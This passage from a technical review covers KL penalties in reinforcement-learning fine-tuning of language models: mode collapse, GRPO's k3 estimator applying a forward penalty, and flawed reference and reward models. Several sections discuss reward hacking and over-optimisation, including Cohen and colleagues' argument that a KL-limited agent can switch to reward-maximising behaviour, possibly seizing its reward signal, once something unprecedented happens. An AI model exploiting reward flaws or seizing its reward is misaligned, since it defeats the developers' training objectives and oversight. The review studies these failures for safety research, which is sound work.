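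Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the policy changes during training. They analyse a policy that has one adjustable score per outcome and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Each outcome's score then grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). If two right answers earn the same reward while the policy still produces some wrong ones, both have the same positive advantage, so the more common answer's score grows faster. In a grid world with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, their baseline found both goals early in training but later went almost exclusively to the one with more paths.

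Sinha and colleagues go too far when they conclude that collapse is inevitable with or without KL regularisation. Their equation contains only the gradient of the reward. A KL penalty adds a gradient that pulls the ratio back towards the anchor's, and the penalised optimum still includes both answers. With a small β that pull is weak, so a run can drift a long way and stop before the penalty corrects it. On this reading, their analysis is compatible with that of GX-Chen and colleagues, because training can lose the rarer answer before it reaches the optimum, even though the optimum includes that answer without ever favouring it.

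Their remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's frequency among the current samples. On a benchmark that asks for all the valid solutions to a problem, this raised the share a language model found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs and from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional shapes. The baseline runs also had a KL penalty towards the original model, but at the strength used it was not enough to preserve the solutions.

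### What survives of "mode-covering"

The usual intuition is partly right, because a forward penalty preserves lower-scoring modes better than a reverse penalty when β is small. The difference can be very large. B keeps 1.3% of the probability under the forward penalty, compared with 4×10⁻¹¹ under the reverse penalty. In the example, the forward penalty also preserved these modes better at matched proxy reward. But a mode with 1% of the probability appears about once in a hundred samples, so most users would notice little difference between 1% and zero. The remaining probability matters more for later training, because a policy that still occasionally produces an answer can learn to produce it more often if the reward changes.

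The mode-covering intuition fails completely for equally rewarded modes, whose proportions are the same under both penalties. It also applies only to the anchor's modes. The forward penalty preserves more of B through a mechanism that does not depend on H, so "mode-covering" is no reason to expect protection against reward hacking.

### Changing the reward to keep several modes

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to fix the target by adjusting the reward, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Training takes a batch of samples and treats every output whose reward is at least some threshold τ as good. Among the good outputs it picks the one with the highest anchor probability, z, and replaces the reward of each good output y by

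R(z) + β·(ln anchor(z) − ln anchor(y)).

The bonus is larger for outputs that are rarer under the anchor. With a reverse KL penalty, it exactly cancels the differences in the anchor's probabilities for good outputs, so the optimal policy gives them all the same probability. The change takes two lines of code and needs no separate measure of diversity.

The proof of equal shares applies only to the reverse penalty, although the paper's simulations show high and even shares under both penalties. Under the forward penalty, the adjusted rewards overcorrect. If the only possible answers are two good ones, and the anchor gives them 90% and 10%, the optimal policy gives them 38% and 62%. A variant in the appendix replaces the anchor probability as well as the reward, which would give equal shares under the forward penalty too.

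In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both about equally often and still learned the required format. The results on open-ended questions are less clear. The authors trained Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward model and scored the results with a different one:

| Method | Score from second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
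| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms that compare several outputs for the same prompt. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so the forward version of MARA is roughly two standard errors ahead of RLOO and the reverse version only about one. A measure of diversity in meaning did not improve. For this task, the paper reports no run with an explicit forward penalty but without MARA, so the forward version's advantage could come from the penalty, from MARA or from both.

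Adding MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for generating molecules in drug discovery, increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules found within a fixed budget. Across two tasks and five random seeds, the increase was about 4% at the lower of two score thresholds and 11 to 12% at the higher one. The number of structurally distinct groups of molecules did not rise, so these modest gains are better evidence of more efficient search than of wider variety.

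MARA also assumes that every answer with a reward above the threshold is good. In the three-answer example, A, B and H all pass a threshold of 0.4. MARA with a reverse penalty would make all three equally likely, raising B from 16% to 33% but also H from 17% to 33%. The method suits tasks where a program checks the answers. With a learned reward model, it can spread probability over answers that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold.

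### Several anchors, and how much data each objective needs

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian et al., 2025) extends both formulas to a penalty averaged over several anchors. The reverse penalty then acts like a single penalty towards the anchors' weighted geometric mean, normalised to sum to one, and the forward penalty like one towards their ordinary weighted average. If one anchor answers in French half the time and another once in 10,000 times, equal weights give French a probability of 1% in the normalised geometric mean and 25% in the ordinary average. An output must have nonzero probability under every anchor to remain possible with the reverse penalty, but under only one anchor with the forward penalty.

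They also prove how the error shrinks as the number n of human comparisons used to train the reward model grows. They measure the error both as the loss in the full penalised objective from using the learned reward instead of the true one, and as the loss in true reward alone.

| Penalty | Loss in the penalised objective | Loss in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | at most order 1/n | at most order 1/√n |
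| Forward | at most order 1/√n | at most order 1/√n |

Aminian and colleagues conclude that the reverse penalty has the better sample complexity for the penalised objective. However, the proofs give only upper bounds, so they do not establish that the forward penalty needs more data. The first column also compares losses in two different objectives. The reverse bound contains a factor of 1/β and larger numerical constants, so with rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 and otherwise equal conditions, it is tighter than the forward bound only when n exceeds about 350,000 times a logarithmic factor. For the loss in true reward, the forward result sets β to 1/n, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

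All four bounds assume that people's choices follow a standard statistical model of preferences and that the true reward is one of a finite set of candidates. They also assume that no policy within a given KL distance makes any output more than C times as likely as the anchor does. The bounds scale with C or its square root, and C can be very large. Within 0.1 nats of the anchor, a policy can make a one-in-a-million output about 12,000 times as likely if the distance is a reverse KL, and about 95,000 times if it is a forward KL. The guarantees are therefore weakest where the policy has moved towards outputs that the anchor rarely produces, which are also the outputs with the fewest human comparisons.

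## How each penalty is computed, and which one the code applies

Fine-tuning changes a policy's parameters in small steps. Each step follows a gradient, written ∇, which gives how fast a quantity changes with each parameter. Computing either KL exactly for a language model would require summing over every possible output, so training code estimates the gradient from samples. A common way of estimating it applies a forward KL penalty where a reverse one was intended.

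### The two gradients

In the reverse KL, the policy appears both as the distribution that supplies the outputs and inside the logarithm. The product rule gives

∇KL(π‖anchor) = Σ_y ∇π(y)·[log(π(y)/anchor(y)) + 1].

The probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero and the "+1" drops out. Replacing ∇π(y) with the equal quantity π(y)·∇log π(y) turns the rest into an average over the policy's own outputs:

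∇KL(π‖anchor) = E_π[log(π(y)/anchor(y))·∇log π(y)].

In the forward KL, the policy appears only inside the logarithm, so the gradient is simpler:

∇KL(anchor‖π) = −E_anchor[∇log π(y)].

A step that reduces the forward KL raises the policy's log-probability on each example from the anchor, including examples of modes the policy has dropped. But when the reverse KL gradient is estimated from the policy's own samples, the estimate contains no term for modes the policy no longer samples.

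The three-answer policy that has almost dropped B gives it a probability of 0.1%, while the anchor gives it 39.9%. If the policy has one adjustable score per answer, the forward penalty raises B's score at a rate of anchor(B) − π(B), or 0.398. The reverse penalty raises it at a rate of 0.0065, about 60 times slower, and most of that comes from the one draw in a thousand that is B. A policy trained with a reverse penalty can therefore take a long time to recover a nearly lost mode, even if the optimal policy includes it.

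### The supervised loss as a forward KL

The supervised loss is the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to examples in a dataset. Adding and subtracting E_p[log p(y)] splits it into two parts:

−E_p[log π(y)] = KL(p‖π) + H(p),

where H(p) = −E_p[log p(y)] is the entropy of the data. The entropy does not depend on the policy, so the loss and the forward KL have the same gradient. Maximising E_π[R] + β·E_p[log π(y)] is therefore the same as maximising the reward with a forward KL penalty towards the data. It requires no reference model. Developers use this identity when they mix pretraining data into reinforcement learning, and the diffusion loss plays a similar role for image and video models.

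The supervised loss is the sum of the anchor's entropy and the forward KL, so the KL can't be read from the loss alone. In the example, the policy that almost drops B has a supervised loss of 2.76 nats against the anchor, of which 0.68 is entropy and 2.08 is forward KL. For a real dataset the entropy is unknown, so one can track changes in the forward KL but not its level. If training reuses a small dataset many times, the dataset itself becomes the anchor, and the penalty then rewards memorising it.

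### Three estimators and two places to put them

If the anchor is a reference model, the code can calculate both models' probabilities for any output. Let r = π_ref(y)/π(y) for an output y drawn from the policy. A blog post by John Schulman popularised three estimators of the reverse KL:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first, k1, follows directly from the definition of KL. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a single sample. k2 is biased but accurate when the two models are close. k3 is never negative and, like k1, is correct on average, because its extra r − 1 term averages to zero over the policy's samples, provided the policy gives some probability to everything the reference model can produce. Zhang and colleagues show that k3 is exactly the KL for distributions that need not sum to one, with r − 1 correcting for the difference in their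 totals.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that k3 generally had a lower error than k1 in simulations with 100 possible outcomes. But k3 can be inaccurate when the policy is much narrower than the reference model, which fine-tuning tends to cause. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two bell curves with standard deviations of 0.2 for the policy and 1 for the reference. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, k1's estimates were all within 0.01 of the true KL of 1.134, while k3's were between 0.66 and 0.98.

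Training needs a good gradient, and a good estimate of the KL's value does not guarantee one. Code can use an estimator k in two ways. PPO normally subtracts β·k from the reward as a plain number, then adjusts each sample's probability according to the combined score. GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, instead adds β·k3 to the loss and differentiates it with the samples held fixed.

The full gradient of an average over the policy's samples has two parts:

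∇E_π[k] = E_π[k·∇log π(y)] + E_π[∇k].

Putting k in the reward gives only the first part, and using it as a loss gives only the second. The table shows the quantity whose gradient each option follows on average, if we treat an output as a single unit and sample from the current policy.

| Estimator | In the reward | As a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | reverse KL | nothing |
| k2 | neither KL | reverse KL |
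| k3 | reverse KL minus forward KL | forward KL |

When k1 is used as a loss, differentiating it removes the reference model term. The remaining gradient, ∇log π(y), averages to zero over samples from π, so the penalty only adds noise. Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π_ref)·∇log π, whose average over the same samples is the reverse KL gradient. k2 therefore gives an unbiased gradient even though it is a biased estimator of the KL value, as Tang and Munos, Liu and colleagues, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) all derive.

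### Why GRPO's penalty is a forward KL

Differentiating k3 with the samples held fixed gives (1 − r)·∇log π(y). The first term averages to zero, as with k1. In the second, the policy's probability cancels:

−E_π[r·∇log π(y)] = −Σ_y π(y)·(π_ref(y)/π(y))·∇log π(y) = −E_{π_ref}[∇log π(y)].

This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL to the reference model. Tang and Munos prove this, although they call this direction "reverse". They found that the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct differentiate KL estimates, as does the published pseudocode for GRPO.

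They regard the resulting penalty as an accident. Multiplying the r − 1 in k3 by any constant λ leaves the estimate of the reverse KL correct on average, because r − 1 averages to zero. When the modified estimator is used as a loss, however, it applies a forward KL penalty of strength λβ. The whole penalty therefore comes from a term that Schulman added only to reduce noise, and the penalty vanishes when λ = 0.

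Using k3 as a loss also changes the policy that training converges to. The reward and penalty balance when R(y) − E_π[R] = β(1 − r) for every output, which rearranges into the forward formula for the optimal policy. In simulations with a reward, Tang and Munos confirmed that policies trained this way approached the forward optimum instead of the exponential tilt.

Liu and colleagues describe the same loss as a biased, first-order approximation of the reverse KL. Both descriptions are right. The correct reverse-KL gradient multiplies each sample's ∇log π by −log r, while the k3 loss multiplies it by 1 − r. These coefficients are nearly equal when r is close to 1 but diverge quickly as r moves away from 1. Similarly, the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal only when the policy is close to the anchor.

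| Sampled output | r | Reverse KL: −log r | k3 loss: 1 − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly less likely under the policy | 1.1 | −0.095 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 times as likely under the policy | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| B, after the policy almost drops it | 399 | −6.0 | −398 |

A positive coefficient lowers the output's probability and a negative one raises it. The middle row matters most for reward hacking. The coefficient of the k3 loss never exceeds 1, so this loss cannot stop a flawed output from becoming more likely if the output's reward exceeds the policy's average by more than β. The coefficient for the reverse KL, by contrast, keeps growing as the output becomes more common.

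### A forward KL estimated from the policy's samples

The last row shows the problem with estimating a forward KL from the wrong sampler. B appears once in a thousand draws and then has a weight of 399. If GRPO samples 16 outputs for the prompt, there is a 98% chance that none of them is B, yet draws of B supply 99.9% of the average update that raises its score.

The k3 loss and a supervised loss on the anchor's outputs have the same average gradient here, but the k3 gradient is much noisier. In the supervised loss, B makes up about 40% of the examples, each with a weight of 1. The k3 loss would need about 660 times as many samples to estimate the pull on B's score equally precisely. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of 1 − r equals the chi-squared divergence from the policy to the reference model, which grows very quickly when the policy rarely produces an output that is common under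 the reference model. In this example, the standard deviation of 1 − r is 12.6, against 0.2 for −log r. A forward penalty measured on the policy's samples is therefore a poor way to recover a lost mode, even though losing a mode greatly increases the exact penalty.

Code usually calculates k3 for each token and adds up the results. On average, this gives the gradient of a forward KL between the two models' next-token distributions, computed on prefixes (the text so far) that the policy wrote. A forward KL over whole outputs would instead use prefixes from the reference model, or from the dataset if the anchor is data.

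Suppose the reference model answers in French half the time and the policy has almost stopped doing so. The k3 loss can act on the choice of the first word on the rare occasions when the policy samples a French one. It hardly ever compares the models in the middle of a French answer, so the policy's French could deteriorate with little effect on the penalty. A supervised loss on French examples covers every word, given the words before it. Tang and Munos point out that the token-by-token k3 loss does not correspond to the gradient of any existing divergence between whole sequences.

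Token-by-token losses also distort the reverse KL. An early token affects which prefixes come later, and therefore how far the models differ on them. The full gradient multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end. Using k2 as a loss on each token omits the later log-ratios, but k1 in the reward includes them if the algorithm credits each token with the penalties that follow it. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise by averaging exactly over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one. The estimator remains unbiased, but the prefixes are still sampled from the policy.

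GRPO often takes several steps on one batch, which introduces another error because after the first step the outputs come from a slightly older policy. Zhang and colleagues show that GRPO's KL term omits the weight needed to correct for this, π(y)/π_old(y). If the code adds the weight and differentiates through both it and k3, it computes the gradient of the reverse KL, but if it treats the weight as a constant, it computes the gradient of the forward KL again.

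Developers who want a reverse penalty can put k1 in the reward, as *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) does when training one language model to imitate another. They can also use k2 as a loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes a hybrid, k3+, that has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. This is exact only for samples from the current policy.

### Experiments on the choice of estimator

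The main experiments use mathematics problems or puzzles with checkable answers. They test whether a penalty works as intended and how it affects accuracy, but not whether it prevents over-optimisation of a learned reward model.

k1 as a loss behaves much as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 problems with β = 0.5, and the run was nearly indistinguishable from one with no penalty. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy moved further from the reference late in training than it did without the penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found more serious trouble. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, k1 as a loss made training unstable at some values of β for Qwen2.5-7B and at three of the four values tried for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they took four steps on each batch instead of one, the Qwen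 runs collapsed at every β. They suggest that the extra noise is responsible.

Putting k3 in the reward was worse, and both models collapsed completely or partially at all four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Shah and colleagues attribute this to bias and high variance. The bias is particularly harmful because the penalty is the reverse KL minus the forward KL, and the subtracted part rewards the policy for giving up outputs that are common under the reference model. When the policy is close to the reference model, the two KLs nearly cancel, so the penalty does little to keep it there.

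The more useful comparison is between the two stable options, k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss. Shah and colleagues trained both models on 7,500 MATH problems for 250 steps. These are the accuracies at β = 0.05, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen, k1 in reward | Qwen, k3 as loss | Llama, k1 in reward | Llama, k3 as loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 48.1 | 41.9 |
| MATH2 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 22.6 | 19.3 |
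| College physics | 50.8 | 42.9 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| College chemistry | 43.1 | 37.3 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| College biology | 64.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

k1 in the reward won every comparison, though by less than a point for Llama in chemistry and biology. It is tempting to read this as a victory for the reverse KL over the forward KL, but the two options also differ in their noise, in whether they account for a token's effect on later ones and in their strength at the same β. Accuracy fell as β rose under both options, so an option could have won simply by restraining the policy less.

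Another of their experiments keeps k3 as the estimator but adds it to both the reward and the loss. This supplies both parts of the gradient, which restores the reverse KL. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.1, accuracy rose over k3 as a loss from 44% to 59% in biology and from 28% to 41% in chemistry, but only from 59% to 60% on MATH500. The half of the gradient that caused collapse by itself therefore helped when combined with the other half. The gains are large on subjects outside the training data, but they come from one model at one β.

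Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 as losses, so placement did not differ. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference model and made rewards less variable. With the 7-billion-parameter model, k3 sometimes gave higher reward and accuracy in the early and middle stages of training. We would expect both results if k3 were simply the weaker penalty at the same β, so they do not show that k2 offers a better trade-off.

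When the policy stays close to the reference model, the choice between k3 as a loss and the correct reverse gradient may hardly matter. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH and plotted the reward against the reverse KL. At β = 0.001, the two gave similar curves. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the two models starting far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 as a loss made little progress. Versions that accounted for later tokens reduced it faster still. Since k3 as a loss does not minimise the reverse KL, this result shows that the code did not optimise its stated objective, but it is weaker evidence about which model would have been more useful.

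Large training systems often generate outputs with a policy that is several updates old, which makes all of these gradients less accurate. Shah and colleagues tested a long delay with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B on number puzzles, using β = 0.005. Training was unstable in three cases: with no penalty, with k1 as a loss, and with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward, which scored 66.4% on MATH500, and with k3 as a loss, which scored 63.7%. Zhang and colleagues also trained on older samples, using corrected KL weights, and gained up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics over DAPO, a method related to GRPO. They also changed the clipping of the sample weights and regularly updated the reference model, so the gain cannot be credited to the KL correction alone.

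## When the reference model and the reward model are wrong outside the data

A reverse KL penalty, even when computed correctly, depends on the reference model's probabilities, which the calculations so far have treated as exact. In practice these probabilities contain errors, and a policy trained for high reward tends to produce outputs where those errors are largest.

### What the reference model has to get right

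Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and these are mostly unlike the reward model's training data. The reverse KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so it then depends on the log-probabilities that the reference model assigns to text or images that were not in its training data.

Suppose developers want the policy to stay close to a trusted distribution, such as the behaviour of careful human writers, and the reference model is an imitation of it. Adding and subtracting ln reference(y) inside the average gives

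KL(π‖trusted) = KL(π‖reference) + E_π[ln(reference(y)/trusted(y))].

The penalty limits only the first term on the right. The second term is how much the reference model overestimates the trusted probabilities, averaged over the policy's outputs. Supervised training does little to limit this term because it minimises the forward KL, KL(trusted‖reference), which barely penalises extra probability on outputs the trusted writers never produce.

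*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, while the reference model and the policy both take it once in a thousand times. KL(trusted‖reference) is only 0.001 nats, so the reference model appears to imitate the trusted people closely. KL(π‖reference) is zero, so the policy incurs no penalty, even though KL(π‖trusted) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action the trusted people never take.

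The identity gives a sufficient condition for safety. If the reference model never gives any output more than C times its trusted probability, KL(π‖trusted) exceeds the measured KL by at most ln C. The ceiling on rare outputs requires only that the reference model give bad outputs a low total probability, but that probability must be very low. With a reverse KL of 1 nat, limiting a bad event to at most 10% of the policy's outputs requires a reference probability below about one in 570,000, and limiting it to 1% requires a probability below about 10⁻⁴⁶.

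A reference model can also be too strict. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied controllers for simulated robots. The reference was a neural network that imitated expert demonstrations and gave, for each situation, a bell curve over possible actions. Away from the demonstrations, the curve's variance fell to almost zero around a poor guess, when it should have grown to reflect the lack of data. The reverse KL between two bell curves contains the squared distance between their means divided by twice the reference variance, so the penalty became very large and pulled the controller towards bad actions. Setting a minimum variance would limit the penalty, but the penalty would still pull the controller towards those actions. The researchers replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty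 grows away from its data, and the controllers then learned much better.

Image models have a milder version of this problem. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that some methods use the pretrained model as the reference without classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. The unguided model can be much weaker, and a strong KL penalty then pulls the policy towards low-quality images. The paper instead uses the guided model as the reference.

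### Why even an ideal imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

Cohen and colleagues argue that better training won't fix a permissive reference model, because a careful imitator should assign some probability to behaviour it cannot rule out.

The theorem concerns an agent that takes actions and receives observations in one long sequence. Trusted humans take the first k actions, and the reference model uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no computer can run exactly, to predict what they would do next. The method averages the predictions of every program that could generate the sequence. It weights each program by its fit to the past and by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight.

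Suppose an event E has never happened before. For every program in the mixture, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-maximising actions. Past data therefore cannot distinguish the two. The longer program's weight in the mixture is lower only by a factor of 2^Δ, where Δ is its extra length. This length covers descriptions of the reward and E, a small constant, and a term that depends on how close the actions should come to the maximum reward.

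Once E happens, the reference model therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour a weight of at least 2^−Δ. The proof shows that a policy that switches completely to this behaviour has a reverse KL below Δ·ln 2 nats, although the theorem as printed has a looser constant. This bound applies to the total KL, so it stays the same however long the agent continues. An agent with a fixed lifetime KL budget can also imitate the reference model until something unprecedented happens and use the budget then.

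More demonstrations help very little. They affect the bound only because more simple events will already have occurred, so the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

How worrying this is depends on Δ. If Δ is 20 bits, the switch requires at most 14 nats of KL divergence. But if the descriptions take up even 100 bytes, the bound is 555 nats, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a policy limited to 10 nats could make the switch. This concern also matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent can get it by seizing control of the reward signal.

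The language-model experiment tests part of the argument. One copy of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model, played a student. The policy played a teacher, with the same Mixtral model as its reference model. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small classifier. A constant KL penalty failed in tuning because it was either outweighed by the reward once the policy found a good strategy or too strong for the policy to learn at all. Cohen and colleagues instead built the policy so that it could not exceed a total reverse KL of 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens.

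The teacher learned to stay silent, which was probably its best available strategy because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns. After those, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With longer episodes and the same KL budget, silence was about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A low average KL per token can therefore accompany a complete change of behaviour.

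GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained teacher's transcripts better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%. Cohen and colleagues doubt, though they did not measure it, that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains such a silent teacher. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from the human data while staying within 10 nats of the model of that data. They discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it had not learned to get enough reward. The reward was also crude, so the experiment is better evidence of how little KL divergence a policy needs to steer its reference model into a simple pattern than of how often this would ruin a well-designed reward.

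Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of predictors that remain plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When these minimums add up to less than one, the agent uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help instead of acting. If a predictor in the set correctly describes the trusted people, the imitator never overestimates their probability of any action. This satisfies the condition above with C = 1, so a limit on KL(π‖imitator) is also a limit on KL(π‖trusted). With suitable settings, there is a high probability that the set always contains the correct predictor, and the chance of asking for help tends to zero.

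No one yet knows how to build this imitator for a large model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend using one when errors could be catastrophic, because its members might all share a blind spot.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A perfect reference model would not remove the problem, because the reward can have errors large enough to outweigh the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. They ask how the reward is distributed when the reference model generates the outputs. It is heavy-tailed if

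e^{tx}·Pr(U > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

In words, very high rewards become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve.

Their first theorem is that, under a heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a reverse KL arbitrarily close to zero. To build one, they give outputs that score above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t and otherwise keep the reference proportions. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, since a share c/t of the outputs now scores above t. The table shows the reverse KL for c = 10 when the reference model's chance of exceeding t is t⁻³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e⁻ᵗ, which is not.

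| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Reverse KL, tail t⁻³ | Reverse KL, tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can get the same gain in average proxy reward at an ever smaller KL by shifting probability to rarer, more extreme outputs. If true quality is light-tailed, it cannot rise much at a tiny KL, so the large proxy reward comes with almost no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The exponentially tilted optimal policy also does not exist in this case, because the average of exp(U/β) under the reference model, where U is the proxy reward, is infinite for every penalty weight β. The objective therefore has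 no maximum at any finite penalty weight.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the KL would more likely grow together, and true quality might then grow too. They worry more about systems that cap the KL or adjust β to hold it at a target, because a policy trained this way can raise its proxy reward without limit only by making its rare exploits more extreme.

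Light tails give the opposite result if the error X and the true quality V are independent. The exponential tilt multiplies each probability by exp(X/β)·exp(V/β), so it shifts probability towards high error and high quality separately. True quality then rises without limit as β falls, provided it has no upper bound. The argument requires the tilt to exist for every β, which is a stricter condition than the reward not being heavy-tailed. For example, a reward with the tail e⁻ᵗ is not heavy-tailed, but it has no optimal policy once β is 1 or less.

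In practice, the assumption that error is independent of quality is less likely to hold than the assumption of light tails. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which all the tails are light, but the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad answers and noisy for middling ones, so almost all extremely high scores go to middling answers. They suggest that a link like this between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

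To check whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, they examined two open models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, while the shape of Starling's was ambiguous. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model also looked normal, with no sign of a heavy tail on this more realistic text.

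An adversarial search for high-scoring inputs also found none that would raise the average reward much for little KL. Producing the best input 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of reverse KL, because the chat model gave that input a log-probability of about −1,340, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a minute part of the input space, and two reward models from 2024 or earlier may not represent later ones. A reward model with a limited input length can give only finitely many scores, so its tail can't be heavy in the strict sense, but it can still do damage if the tail looks heavy up to large enough scores.

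### The forward penalty under the same test

The forward KL does worse on this test. This follows from a short derivation from its formula, not from a theorem of Kwa and colleagues. If the policy matches the anchor except that, with probability ε, it produces one particular output, its forward KL is at most −ln(1 − ε). A budget of K nats therefore allows ε = 1 − e^−K, which is 1% at K = 0.01 and 9.5% at K = 0.1. The bound holds for any output, however improbable under the anchor. If the reward has no upper limit, the policy can raise its average reward by any amount within a fixed budget by producing an output with a high enough score. This is true whatever the tails of the reward under the anchor, and the three policies in the table have forward KLs of about 0.105, 0.010 and 0.00001 in every case.

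A reverse KL penalty limits how much reward a policy can gain when rewards under the reference model have a light tail. If those rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy with a reverse KL of K nats can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K), or 0.45σ at 0.1 nats. With a forward KL of 0.1 nats, a policy can put 9.5% of its probability on an output that scores 100σ above average, which raises its average reward by 9.5σ.

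At these budgets, about 90% of the outputs still come from the anchor's distribution. An exploit that produces worthless answers therefore lowers average true quality by at most a tenth, even with unlimited reward. But if the answers are dangerous, a policy that gives them even 1% of the time may be unusable.

A bounded reward limits the damage in practice. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 9.5% of the probability raises the average by at most 0.095, so the policy gains less from a single extreme output. Many reward models have unbounded scores, but developers can clip them. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can distort the goal when real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, because the clipped reward no longer reflects the largest ones.

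The other limit is exploration. If the policy initially produces a flawed output once in a billion times, a run of a million samples has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. This protects against isolated flaws much better than against gradual ones. When each slightly longer answer scores slightly higher, the policy can reach extreme lengths that it would never have sampled at the start, because every step makes the next one more likely. The reverse penalty keeps growing as these outputs become rarer under the reference model, whereas the forward penalty grows only as the policy becomes less likely to produce the reference model's outputs.

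### An unreliable check against no check

Data anchoring needs no reference model, so it avoids the problems caused by a reference model that is too permissive or falsely confident. This supports Ye and colleagues' argument for data anchoring in diffusion models. In at least one experiment with video models, the KL to the reference stayed stable while quality fell, as one would expect if the reference were too permissive.

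The forward penalty has no term for unfamiliar outputs, so the only check on them is the reward model, which, like the reference model, is least reliable there. The reverse penalty can still help when the reference model is somewhat inaccurate. Suppose a flawed output has a trusted probability of one in a billion, the reference model overestimates it a thousandfold, and the policy gives it a probability of 0.1. The error lowers the reverse KL from 1.75 nats to 1.06, which is still well above the forward KL of 0.105. The forward penalty compares better when the reference model is badly wrong, either because it assigns the flaw an ordinary probability or because it assigns good new outputs probabilities as low as those of bad ones. A language model's low probability is probably a useful warning for gibberish, but evidently not for a simple, repetitive pattern such as the teacher's silence.

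### Penalising unsupported outputs directly

A third approach is to estimate where the reward model has data and penalise the policy for leaving that region. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). They train the reward model to predict both the reward and the next token of the responses in its training data. During reinforcement learning, a token counts as unsupported if this model gives it a probability below one in 10,000.

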